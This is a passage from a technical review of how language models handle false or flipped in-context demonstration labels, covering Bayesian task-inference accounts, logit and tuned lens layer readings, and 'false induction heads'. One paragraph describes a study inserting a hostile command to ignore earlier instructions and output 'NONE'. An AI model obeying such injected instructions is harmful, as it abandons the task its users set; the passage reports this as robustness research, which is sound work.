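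The paper's main theorem states that, with enough examples, the predictor settles on the right task and makes as few errors as possible. This requires each example to provide more information about the task than is lost in the unnatural jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a real biography would seldom contain. The task must also be among those in the training data. In the paper's tests on artificial data with five tasks, small transformers failed on prompts from tasks they had never seen. Taken strictly, the second condition means that a model could follow flipped labels only if its training text contained something like them.

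### An illustration with flipped labels

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the task is either ordinary or flipped sentiment labelling, and the odds that it is flipped start at 1 to 10,000. In either task, 5% of the labels are mistakes. An example with a flipped label then has a probability of 0.95 under the flipped task and 0.05 under the ordinary one, so each such example multiplies the odds of the flipped task by 19.

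| Flipped examples | Odds of flipped to ordinary | Weight of the flipped task | Probability of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 1 | 19 to 10,000 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 361 to 10,000 | 3% | 8% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 10,000 | 41% | 42% |
| 4 | 130,321 to 10,000 | 93% | 89% |
| 5 | 2,476,099 to 10,000 | 99.6% | 95% |

The first two examples hardly affect the answer, and the next two reverse it, although all four carry the same amount of evidence.

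Real models change their answers more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still close to an even split after eight flipped film reviews. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this in the equation behind their S-shaped curves:

```
log odds of the new task  =  b + γ × N^(1 − α)
```

Here b is the log of the starting odds, N is the number of examples, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. If α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the illustration, where b is −9.2 and γ is 2.9. If α is above zero, each further example adds less than the one before. With α at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the flipped task would need ten examples instead of four to become more likely than the ordinary one.

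Swapped names can also reveal a prior too weak to show without examples. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's internal activity in one of two ways and used examples to teach it to name the disturbance. They then swapped the two names. Gemma 4 31B leaned weakly toward the true names, which may reflect such a prior.

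### The careless labeller

A correct label divides the odds of the flipped task by 19, so eight flipped and eight correct labels leave the odds unchanged. This would explain why random labels often do little harm.

But labels drawn at random don't always split evenly. Out of 16 random labels in a two-class task, ten or more are wrong about 23% of the time. That gives a surplus of at least four wrong labels, enough for a reader who considered only these two tasks to favor the flipped one and confidently reverse nearly all its answers. If its accuracy was otherwise 90%, it would average about 72% with 16 random labels. With 100 random labels, it would be misled on about 38% of prompts.

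Someone looking at 16 reviews with ten wrong labels would probably conclude instead that the labeller wasn't paying attention. So the illustration needs a third hypothesis, a careless labeller who assigns labels at random, which gives every label a probability of 0.5. One correct label and one wrong one together then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 under either of the other tasks. Each such pair therefore multiplies the odds of carelessness by about 5.3.

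Suppose the prior odds of a careless labeller are also 1 to 10,000. After eight correct and eight wrong labels, the odds favour a careless labeller by 59 to 1. That labeller's next label is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the probability of the right answer falls from 95% to about 51%. With ten wrong labels out of 16, carelessness is favoured over the flipped task by about 1,600 to 1, so the predictions are no longer confidently reversed.

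Random labels should then push accuracy towards chance, though how far depends on how the model picks its answer. If it samples from its probabilities, it will be right about 51% of the time. If it always chooses the more probable label, it could in principle still be right nearly every time, because the right label is still slightly more probable. In practice, even a slight preference for the most frequent or most recent label would reverse that difference. Probabilities should therefore worsen sooner and more reliably than accuracy, and *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* reports this pattern.

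Suppose a model gives weight c to the possibility that the examples were labelled carelessly, and otherwise answers as it does with correct labels. Its accuracy on a two-class task should then fall from a to (1 − c)a + c/2. GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.3% to 53.6%, which would put c at about 91%. GPT-NeoX fell only from 88.3% to 84.3% when Yoo and colleagues shuffled the labels, which gives about 10%. For LLaMA-2 70B, a loss of 0.51 in log likelihood implies a c between 80% and 90%, assuming that the model gave the right label a probability of at least 0.9 when the demonstrations were correct.

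These estimates of c are rough. They can be too low for a model that always picks the more probable label, and too high for one that has a favourite label. But the spread is wide, and GPT-NeoX's figure is far below the 98% that the illustration gives for 16 evenly mixed labels. Either such models assign carelessness a very low prior probability, or they are slow to detect that inputs and labels don't match. The second seems more likely for small models, which were also poor at learning "foo" and "bar". Kossen and colleagues found that models became less certain as random labels accumulated, which fits the careless labeller much better than a series of confident reversals.

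The calculation assumes that the careless labeller will also label the query. That is reasonable for a system trained to continue text, but most users don't want the query labelled carelessly. A person who noticed that the labels were random would ignore them and judge the review. Kossen and colleagues suggest that capable models might detect that answers are random and imitate them.

### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

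Choosing among known tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Kossen and colleagues tested learned to identify which of two people had written a private message that was in no training text. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) extends the Bayesian account to cover such cases. In this version, the training data contains clusters of similar tasks instead of a fixed list, and a new task can lie between clusters or some way outside them.

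They worked this out for tasks in which the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so that a list of weights defines each task. Examples have two effects. They change how plausible each cluster is, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, and they move the centre of each cluster toward the task in the prompt, which they call shifting. With a single input, the shifted centre is:

```
new centre  =  w* + (w − w*) / (1 + δ × sum of the squared inputs)
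```

Here w is the old centre, w* is the weight that the examples follow, and δ is small when the tasks in a cluster differ little compared with the noise in their answers. If δ is 0.01 and the squared inputs average 1, then 16 examples leave 86% of the original distance between w and w*, and 400 examples leave 20%. A cluster's plausibility can change much faster than this distance, so the model mostly retrieves the nearest known task when it has few examples and learns the task that the examples follow when it has many.

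More examples can therefore make the error rise before it falls. If the inputs resemble those of a familiar but wrong task, the first few examples lead the model to retrieve that task, and only later ones correct it. In one of Lin and Lee's simulations, the model gave increasing weight to the wrong task up to about 32 examples. They also gave GPT-3.5 one correct example of translating a question about the colour of an apple from English to Korean. When the next question was about a banana, the model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. Brown and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they tested GPT-3 on predicting a passage's last word. Its score fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues attribute such dips to the distracting layout of a few-shot prompt, and these scores don't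 rule that out.

Wrong labels should produce the opposite curve when researchers score the familiar task. A few nearly right examples help the model to retrieve it, then further examples teach the false version. Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 21(?)28=50. Converted from their error rates, the results are:

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Anything else |
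|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

With no examples, GPT-4 often responded with a question about what the operation was. One or two examples were enough to suggest addition, even though their answers were wrong as sums, and by eight examples most of its answers were one more than the sum. Later examples had less influence. The ratio of "plus one" answers to ordinary sums rose almost fivefold between four and eight examples, but only by about half between eight and 16. This resembles the diminishing returns in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, although an average over many prompts can also flatten because a few of them keep producing ordinary sums.

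Lin and Lee also extended Min and colleagues' random-label test past 32 examples, using five of the datasets and five newer models, including GPT-4. Error began to rise after far fewer examples with random labels than with correct ones, so prompt length alone can't explain the rise.

### Instructions as a competing source of evidence

A written instruction is also evidence about the task. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) treat an instruction as a prior with two properties. Specificity is how much it narrows down the task, and reliability is the probability that it is about the right task. They measure an instruction's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount.

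Six language models were tested on a problem simple enough that the best answer is known. The prompt lists a few numbers, called demonstrations, scattered around a hidden mean, and the model has to predict the next one. The prompt may also include a sentence giving a likely value for the mean and the uncertainty of that value. An ideal predictor, used as a reference, weights each source by its precision. Suppose the sentence puts the mean at 510 and is precise enough to count as 36 demonstrations, while four demonstrations in the prompt average 560. The best prediction is then (36 × 510 + 4 × 560) / 40, or 515.

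With reasoning off, each of the five models that could run that way got less than a third of the value that the reference did from such a precise sentence, because the demonstrations outweighed it. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B predicted almost as well as the reference. Reasoning wasn't enough for Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran only with reasoning and did clearly worse than the reference when it had a single demonstration, or for gpt-oss-20b, which made arithmetic mistakes.

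Nguyen and colleagues then told three of the models that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, and made it wrong at that rate.

| Predictor | Value of the sentence, in demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Reference | 5.0 |
| Predictor that never revises its 90% trust | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | about 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | about two thirds of the reference |
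| GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | about 1 |

Nearly all of the value comes from checking the instruction against the demonstrations, which the models could do only when they were able to reason first. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations should accompany an instruction that may be wrong.

This study used only genuine demonstrations, so it can't show whether reasoning also helps a model disregard false ones. But if models that answer without reasoning give demonstrations too much weight, a correct instruction will often fail to outweigh false ones. This fits the results on Mishra and colleagues' violence reports, where written definitions gave little protection.

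Another of its experiments suggests that such distrust could come from training. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on prompts in which 90% of the descriptions were relevant. The networks still gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88 when every description in the test was relevant. Similarly, how much a language model discounts labels that could be careless may depend on how common careless labels were in its training data.

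### Objections to the Bayesian account

In *In-Context Fixation*, when the demonstrations had assorted nonsense labels, the models put much of their probability on the nonsense words and almost none on the right animal. Liu argues that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would instead treat such labels as uninformative, because they match no coherent task, and return to sensible answers.

This doesn't follow, because the careless labeller can use any set of words. If someone writes "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb" at random after each description, each label has a probability of one in five, and a given sequence of eight has a probability of about 1 in 390,000. The same labels would be almost impossible in an ordinary animal-naming task, so a reader who considers both hypotheses should expect another of the five words. The models put less probability on those words than this reader would.

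The right answer can be read from the model's middle layers but is gone by the last layer. Liu's other objection is that no Bayesian calculation made in a single pass would compute an answer and then discard it.

The usual reply is that the Bayesian account describes a model's outputs and makes no claim about its layers. The neuroscientist David Marr drew this distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it. Liu accepts part of the reply, saying in the paper's review of earlier work that it does not contest such descriptions of what models compute. The formula even gives a reason to expect the pattern, because applying it requires finding the answer under every plausible task, including the ordinary one, before weighing those answers against each other. Under a flipped task, the natural order is to work out the true label and then reverse it.

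If the account is compatible with any sequence of internal steps, then evidence about those steps can't support it either, so it has to be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues provide the best test of this. They added a vector to a model's internal activity to make a behaviour more or less likely, a method known as activation steering, and treated this as a change in the prior. On the log scale, the effects of steering and of examples added up. For prompts that gave the model a personality, the equation predicted how many examples would make the model switch behaviour, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual switching points. However, the equation describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts, and steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, which the researchers don't conclusively explain.

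The order of the examples is a more serious problem for this account because it concerns the model's outputs. A reasoner who treats the examples as independent samples of one task should ignore their order, since multiplying their likelihoods in any order gives the same result. Models don't ignore it. In Liu's test, a single corrective example changed everything when it came last and nothing when it came first. If the task might change partway through the prompt, recent examples would deserve more trust, but hardly that much. Each added hypothesis also makes the account harder to refute.

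### When following the examples is right

Whether a label is wrong depends on what the writer means by it. In medicine, a "positive" test result is often bad news. Similarly, a company that searches its reviews for complaints might label every complaint "positive" because it matches the search. Its examples would look like sentiment examples with flipped labels, and a model that labeled the reviews by sentiment instead would get every case wrong.

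A mistake can produce the same prompt as deliberate relabelling. If a programmer accidentally swaps the codes for the two classes, all the labels are reversed, but the programmer still wants the true ones. More demonstrations can't help the model tell the two cases apart, because both predict the same labels and their relative odds never change. The difference doesn't matter for pure text prediction, since the next label is reversed either way, but a reversed answer is wrong for the user if the swap was accidental. Only information from outside the examples can show which case applies, such as an instruction, a definition of the labels or knowledge of where the data came from.

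Researchers have therefore scored the same behaviour in opposite ways. Wei and colleagues treated following flipped labels as an ability that large models acquire, while Halawi and colleagues treated it as a failure to resist false demonstrations. Both treatments are reasonable for their purposes. In Lin and Lee's arithmetic test, adding one was the better reading, because the prompt used "(?)" for the operation and included an instruction to work from the examples. With an ordinary plus sign, the examples would more likely have been mistakes.

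Scattered errors are easier to judge. If two labels out of 16 are wrong, no sensible relabelling explains them, and the model would be wrong to repeat them. If about half are wrong, the examples give the model no rule to follow, and it serves the user best by judging the query independently, even though it could only guess a careless labeller's next label.

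## How the answer changes from layer to layer

Incorrect demonstrations might lead to a wrong answer by preventing the model from forming the right one, or the model might form the right answer in earlier layers and lose it in later ones. Researchers distinguish these cases by reading the model's predictions at intermediate layers.

### The logit lens

A blogger with the pseudonym nostalgebraist introduced the usual method, the logit lens, in 2020. Suppose a model with 28 layers reads the film prompt, and a researcher wants to know which label it favours after layer 16. The steps are:

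1. Take the residual stream vector at the final colon after layer 16.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit.
4. Compare the scores for "negative" and "positive", or convert all the scores into probabilities.

With h for the vector after a given layer and W for the output matrix, this is:

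```
scores  =  W · norm( h )
```

At the last layer, the model itself performs this calculation, so the reading must match the real output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks that they match for every prompt.

Suppose the correct label is "negative", and it scores one point higher than "positive" after layer 16. That gives it 73% of the probability that the two labels share. If "positive" is two points ahead after layer 28, the share for "negative" falls to 12%, and the later layers have reversed a correct answer.

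Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so reading the answer at layer 16 gives the same result as running the model with the outputs of all later layers set to zero. Researchers therefore also call this method "early exit".

The logit lens works better on some models than on others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for two model families, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. The lens can also favour certain words whatever the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.007 bits on the same measure. If one of the favoured words is a label, the bias can be mistaken for the model's answer.

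### The tuned lens and the probe

Belrose and colleagues corrected for this with the tuned lens, which adds a small trained adjustment for each layer. A probe goes further and replaces the model's output step entirely:

```
logit lens:   scores  =  W · norm( h )
tuned lens:   scores  =  W · norm( A·h + b )
probe:        scores  =  V·h + c
```

The logit lens needs no training. For the tuned lens, researchers fit A and b so that the reading from a middle layer comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction on ordinary text. For a probe, they fit V and c to the right answers for a particular task. Unlike a probe's training, the tuned lens's training does not reward finding anything beyond what the model goes on to predict. Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output. In a layer of Pythia-410M, the effects of these erasures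 on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

The logit lens and trained probes can produce different results on the same model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compares cases where a model's written reasoning was faithful with cases where it wasn't. The logit lens couldn't separate them, with an average difference of only 0.017 points just before the last layer, so the researchers relied on trained probes. But when they shifted the model's activations along a direction taken from a probe, the model's error rate stayed at zero at all nine layers they tried. In most of those test cases, the model bypassed its written reasoning anyway, so this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe found.

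Neither lens reveals much about the first layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that readings from early layers are mostly very common words, even with a tuned lens. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained a lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common word, so they attribute it to the early layers themselves.

### False demonstrations in eleven models

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to track the effect of false demonstrations across the layers of eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters. Their 14 classification datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, entailment and topics. They added a toy task in which the model sorts words such as "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals.

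The experiments used 1,000 prompts for every model and dataset, each with up to 40 demonstrations. The limit was 20 for GPT2-XL because its context window is too short for 40. All the main results use calibrated accuracy.

The accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels grew with the number of demonstrations on most datasets. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's average accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half-correct ones. Both of these drops were slightly smaller than they would be if accuracy fell in proportion to the share of wrong labels (about 18 points for random labels and 14 for half-correct ones).

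Halawi and colleagues checked whether GPT-J was copying the false rule by measuring how often it chose the permuted label relative to guessing, which they call the permuted score. On the tasks with more than two classes, the average score rose steadily and had doubled after 40 demonstrations.

The doubling doesn't rule out confusion. If a model is right 70% of the time on a four-class task and spreads its errors evenly, it chooses the permuted label 10% of the time, for a score of 0.4. If the model were reduced to pure guessing, the score would rise to 1 without any copying. GPT-J also came to choose the permuted label more often than the other labels, which is stronger evidence of copying because confusion alone wouldn't produce it.

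### The critical layer

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations were correct or wrong. In later layers, it kept rising toward the output with correct labels, but peaked and then fell with permuted or random labels. Halawi and colleagues call the point of divergence the critical layer, defined as the layer where the gap first reaches half its final size, and they call the later fall in accuracy overthinking.

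In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the critical layer came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, even though the tasks ranged from film reviews to entailment. It was layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and layers 10 to 13 of 44 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX. The critical layer therefore comes between about a quarter and half of the way through these models. Halawi and colleagues call all the layers after it "late", although they make up more than half of the network.

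"Overthinking the Truth" suggests that the split comes at this depth because a model has to work out what each demonstration's label should be before it can register that the label is wrong. That would explain why the early layers treat true and false demonstrations alike. A search for the components responsible led to a few attention heads, called false induction heads.

### How much of the right answer is there

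Halawi and colleagues then compared the full models with versions that had lost their late layers:

| Model | Layers kept | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers dropped | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

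These figures are the best test of the conjecture that a model given false demonstrations still encodes the right answer. Dropping the last 12 layers of GPT-J, nearly half the network, raised accuracy by 10.3 points. So for at least one prompt in ten, the answer read from layer 16 must have been correct and the final answer wrong.

But early exit recovers only part of the accuracy lost to false labels. It recovered 37% of GPT-J's 28.1-point loss, 22% of GPT2-XL's loss and 5% of GPT-NeoX's. GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the paper's standard errors, which are about 1.5 points.

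The lens's limits are unlikely to fully explain why it reads the right answer less often at layer 16 when the labels are permuted. The last column shows that with correct demonstrations, the lens reads the right answer from the same layer of GPT-J 64.0% of the time, almost as often as the full model gives it. With permuted labels, the rate is 16 points lower. So on many prompts, the false demonstrations had either already stopped the right answer from forming or moved it to where the output step can't read it. In either case, more than half of the loss in accuracy was visible before the late layers ran.

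Guessing would average 36% or 37% accuracy on these datasets, which have two to 14 classes. With permuted labels, the full GPT-J model was therefore close to chance overall, while the predictions read from its layer 16 were about 11 points above chance. The description "the model knows the answer but gives the wrong one" fits only a minority of prompts.

The middle-layer answers may also be weaker than their accuracy suggests. The gap between correct and false demonstrations opened as the label words began to gain probability. Before that, the lens can assign the right label a higher probability than the wrong one while giving nearly all the probability to words that aren't labels. A correct reading at that depth is a slight preference between two unlikely words rather than a formed answer.

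### How general the pattern is

Accuracy also peaked before the last layer in the other models, including the instruction-tuned ones. The result was most consistent in Llama-2-7B, where stopping at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets. The evidence is weaker for three of the four Pythia models and the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX, where stopping at one fixed layer beat the full model on 11 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets, the toy task and a version of the film reviews with different labels). If each task were a coin toss, at least 11 wins would occur about one time in ten, and more often if the researchers picked the stopping layer after seeing the results.

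The pattern also depends on how the prompt is worded. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt phrasings on film reviews. For ten of them, accuracy with false demonstrations rose and then fell across the layers. Four didn't show the effect, and one gave poor results even with correct labels. Without calibration, the middle-layer readings were much noisier and sometimes no better than guessing, though early exit still helped on most tasks.

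Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to extend the finding to BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens doesn't work. On a three-class entailment task, accuracy with false demonstrations peaked early at 40% to 45%, then fell to chance at the output. This is useful confirmation because the tuned lens corrects a known bias in the logit lens, but the peak is modest, at most 12 points above chance.

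### Labels without a usual meaning

Halawi and colleagues tested whether a model given permuted labels just learns new names for the classes, unaffected by the labels being false. They replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" as the labels for the film reviews, again swapping the two. If the model were only learning names, the layer readings should look the same for both pairs of labels.

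Early exit gave better than chance accuracy despite the false demonstrations when the labels were real words, but not when they were letters. Accuracy still fell in the later layers with letters. This makes sense if the correct reading in the middle layers comes from training, where the model learned to link an admiring review with "positive" but not with "A".

The results with letters as labels also show that a late fall in accuracy isn't always the loss of a right answer. If the middle layers are at chance and the final layer is worse, the final layer is below chance, so the later layers must have learned the swapped rule. This counts as overthinking under the paper's scoring, even though there was no earlier answer to override. With real labels, some of the late fall could also come from learning the swapped rule, on top of an answer that came from the model's prior.

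### Early exit with correct labels

Halawi and colleagues were surprised to find that models tended to overthink even with correct demonstrations. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets. This improvement is barely visible in the table's averages. Stopping at the listed layers lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 1.5 points and GPT2-XL's by 0.5, and raised GPT-NeoX's by 0.5.

GPT-NeoX gained 0.9 points from early exit with false labels and about half as much with correct ones. A model's last layers help predict ordinary text, and some of what they do may be unhelpful for classification. Researchers who test early exit only on false demonstrations will count the general benefit of skipping these layers as evidence of overriding. This objection doesn't apply to GPT-J, which gained a lot from early exit with false labels and lost accuracy with correct ones.

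### The readings from Llama-3.2-1B

Liu reports a much stronger pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. In the test where every demonstration was labelled "cat" and every item to classify was a dog, the logit lens showed the model favouring "dog" on almost all items at layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer and then overrides it.

A simpler possible explanation for the readings is that the middle layers give "dog" a higher score than "cat" whatever the description says. This bias would produce 100% accuracy on a test with only dogs and zero on a test with only cats. Liu scored only one class, so the lens results can't distinguish the bias from real recognition. Such a bias wouldn't be unusual, because the logit lens is known to be biased towards particular words until the last layers.

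The balanced control prompts add to the doubt, because accuracy with them was also almost 100% at layers 9 to 11 and then fell to 49% at the output. If the middle layers really recognised every dog, correct and balanced demonstrations made the model lose about half of its right answers. Halawi and colleagues found no drop that large with correct labels. The model would produce the same numbers without recognising any dogs if its middle layers favoured "dog" and its later layers did so less.

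Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt cancels out any bias in the lens, since both use the same lens and the same words. That is true of the difference between their scores, which is large in the upper layers. But it doesn't support the claim about layers 9 to 11, where the two kinds of prompt score the same. Liu also tested the reverse case, with every demonstration labeled "dog" and cats to classify, but reports only the final answers. Lens readings for the cats, or a calibrated score over both classes, would settle the question.

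Real recognition is still quite possible, since the model does well on this task without demonstrations. Liu's causal tests, which don't depend on the lens, confirm that the upper layers carry much of the demonstrations' effect, but they don't show that the middle layers could tell a dog from a cat. Until someone checks this, the lens readings are weak support for Liu's objection to the Bayesian account, because that objection relies on the model computing the right answer and then discarding it.

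### False text about an image

A picture makes the conflict cleaner, because the evidence for the right answer is in the image and the misleading claim is in the text. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, gave five models that accept both images and text a picture with a false statement about it, such as a red car with text calling it blue. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly five times out of five when the text was true, so failures couldn't come from an inability to recognize what was in the picture.

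A positive log ratio between the probability of the answer in the picture (e.g. "red") and that of the answer in the text (e.g. "blue") means that the model favors the picture's answer at that layer. When LLaVA-1.6-7B ended up repeating the false text, this log ratio was positive on average in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones.

The researchers also looked for the layer where each prediction changed most abruptly. That change was toward the text's answer in 85% of the failures, and toward the picture's answer in 89% of the cases where the model resisted the false text. These percentages are less informative than they look, because the researchers had sorted the cases by final answer, and a prediction that ends on the text's answer will usually have moved toward it at some point. It is more informative that the predictions in the failures initially favored the picture's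 answer.

Restoring the middle-layer answer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When the model had dropped a confident middle-layer prediction, the researchers blended it back into the output. This raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the conflicting questions from 42.4% to 49.5%, correcting about one error in eight, and raised the stronger Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 75.6% to 77.4%. LLaVA-1.6 reached only 45.9% when they used the same layer for every question instead of choosing it case by case, so the layer where the answer changes must vary considerably between questions.

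Hostile instructions can have a similar effect. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues inserted a command to ignore the earlier instructions and output "NONE". GPT-NeoX scored higher when they stopped it at layer 20 than when they ran all 44 layers, and on some tasks stopping early also gave a higher score than using no demonstrations.

### Late layers that help

Changes in the late layers can also improve the answer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks the probability of a word through a 28-layer model that has been told not to produce it. The probability stays close to zero until about layer 21, then starts to rise. It peaks around layer 25 and falls again when the model follows the instruction, but keeps rising when the model produces the word anyway. Stopping this model at layer 25 would remove the late drop in probability that makes it follow the instruction.

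*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested models on tasks they can't do without demonstrations, such as working out which arithmetic operation a prompt is using, and made one demonstration follow a different operation. Across four models with up to eight billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points. Of the answers that Qwen3-4B changed from right to wrong, 81% used the operation from the false demonstration.

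Probes found both operations in the early and middle layers. The lens showed almost nothing until the late layers, where both appeared together. This table gives the average probability of each operation at four depths:

| Point in the network | Correct operation | False operation |
|---|---|---|
| First clear sign of either | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Next layer shown | 0.154 | 0.126 |
| Highest reading | 0.517 | 0.297 |
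| Last layer | 0.393 | 0.221 |

The two operations start out equally probable, and the correct one then pulls ahead until it is nearly twice as probable as the other. The model never represents the correct operation alone. On average, the late layers favour the right rule, but not strongly enough to prevent many errors. Jiao and colleagues describe this as a conflict that arises in the earlier layers and that the late layers sometimes resolve badly.

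When only the demonstrations define the operation, the model has no learned answer to start from. With a bad film review, by contrast, it can use its training to reach "negative" before the demonstrations have any effect. A right answer followed by a late override is therefore most likely when the demonstrations contradict something the model learned in training.

Even then, evidence from late layers alone can't show where the error starts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave Qwen3-4B demonstrations of false scientific rules and looked for neurons that favoured the false answer. The strongest candidates were in layers 33 to 35, but the search covered only layers 24 to 35. Resetting 50 of these neurons to the values they had without demonstrations moved the margin between the true and false answers by only 0.07. If that margin is a difference between logits, the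 odds of the true answer over the false one rose by about 7%. Most of the false rules' effect must have come through other parts of the model.

### Wrong answers that form earlier

Some errors seem to form well before the late layers. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often corrected a false claim when it appeared alone, but went along with it when it was part of a routine writing task. The paper compared 134 such pairs of prompts in Qwen3.5-9B. The model's internal vectors for the two kinds of response overlapped at layers 3 to 7, were furthest apart at layers 11 to 23, and were slightly closer again by layers 27 to 31.

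Chen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers commit the model to going along with the false claim. At the claim, the model's vectors were nearly identical whether the claim stood alone or was part of a writing task, and its next-word predictions were about equally uncertain, which they take as a sign that the model still detects the error. But the two prompts in each pair differ in wording as well as in the response they lead to, so the difference in the middle layers might reflect only the type of prompt. Comparing writing tasks that produced a correction with ones that didn't would remove this problem.

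Wrong answers form earliest in a model that processes sound. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 73 clips that Qwen3-Omni identified correctly by listening but got wrong when given only its own written caption. For instance, it recognised a lion from its roar but answered "wolf" from the caption. The wrong idea typically became dominant 12% of the way through the network, around layer 6 of 48. In 85% of cases it was in place before the output layer, and the model usually didn't revise it.

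This failure differs from copying a false label. The caption left out the detail that identified the sound, so the model had no right answer to override. The early timing is also uncertain, since Fan and colleagues describe early-layer lens readings as noisy and restrict their main claims to the middle of the network. Still, stopping such a model early wouldn't recover the right answer, because early exit can help only when the right answer forms before the wrong one. The final output doesn't show when that has happened.

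## The components that carry wrong labels to the answer

Layer-by-layer readings show roughly at which layer a wrong answer overtakes the correct one, but not which components produce it. Only attention moves information between positions, so the label on an earlier demonstration can affect the answer only through attention heads. Researchers have looked for the heads that carry most of the label information, then changed those heads' outputs to see whether the answer changes.

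### Induction heads

The search started from a known type of head that copies text. Suppose a model has read the bird name "waxwing", which it splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and later meets "w" again. An induction head finds the earlier "w" and promotes the token that followed it, "ax". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, use this example to explain the mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues had described in 2021 in models with only two layers. It takes two steps:

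1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "ax" records that "w" came before it.
2. At the second "w", the induction head looks for positions that record a preceding "w". It finds "ax" and raises that token's score.

This kind of copying needs an exact match, and the query in a few-shot prompt is usually new text. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for heads that match on meaning instead. In their toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, "beet" might follow "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", all falsely labelled "sport". A false induction head, as they define it, has three properties:

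- It is label-attending, which means that it concentrates its attention on the labels of earlier demonstrations.
- It is class-sensitive, so for "beet" it favours the labels that follow other plants.
- It is label-promoting, so it makes the labels it attends to more likely as answers.

None of these properties depends on the labels being false. If "tomato" and "garlic" had the label "plant", the same head would presumably promote "plant". The name describes what the head does in a prompt with wrong labels, but doesn't mean that the head specialises in errors.

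### The prefix-matching score

Halawi and colleagues measured the first two properties with a prefix-matching score, using the attention from the query to each label:

```
score  =  attention to labels of same-class demonstrations
          −  attention to labels of other demonstrations / (number of classes − 1)
```

Here "class" means the true class of the input, whatever its label. The table shows invented attention weights for three heads when the query is "beet". The labels are flipped so that plants are labeled "sport", sports are labeled "animal" and animals are labeled "plant".

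| Attention to | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sport" after tomato | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| "animal" after hockey | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| "plant" after horse | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| "sport" after garlic | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| "animal" after tennis | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| "plant" after cow | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
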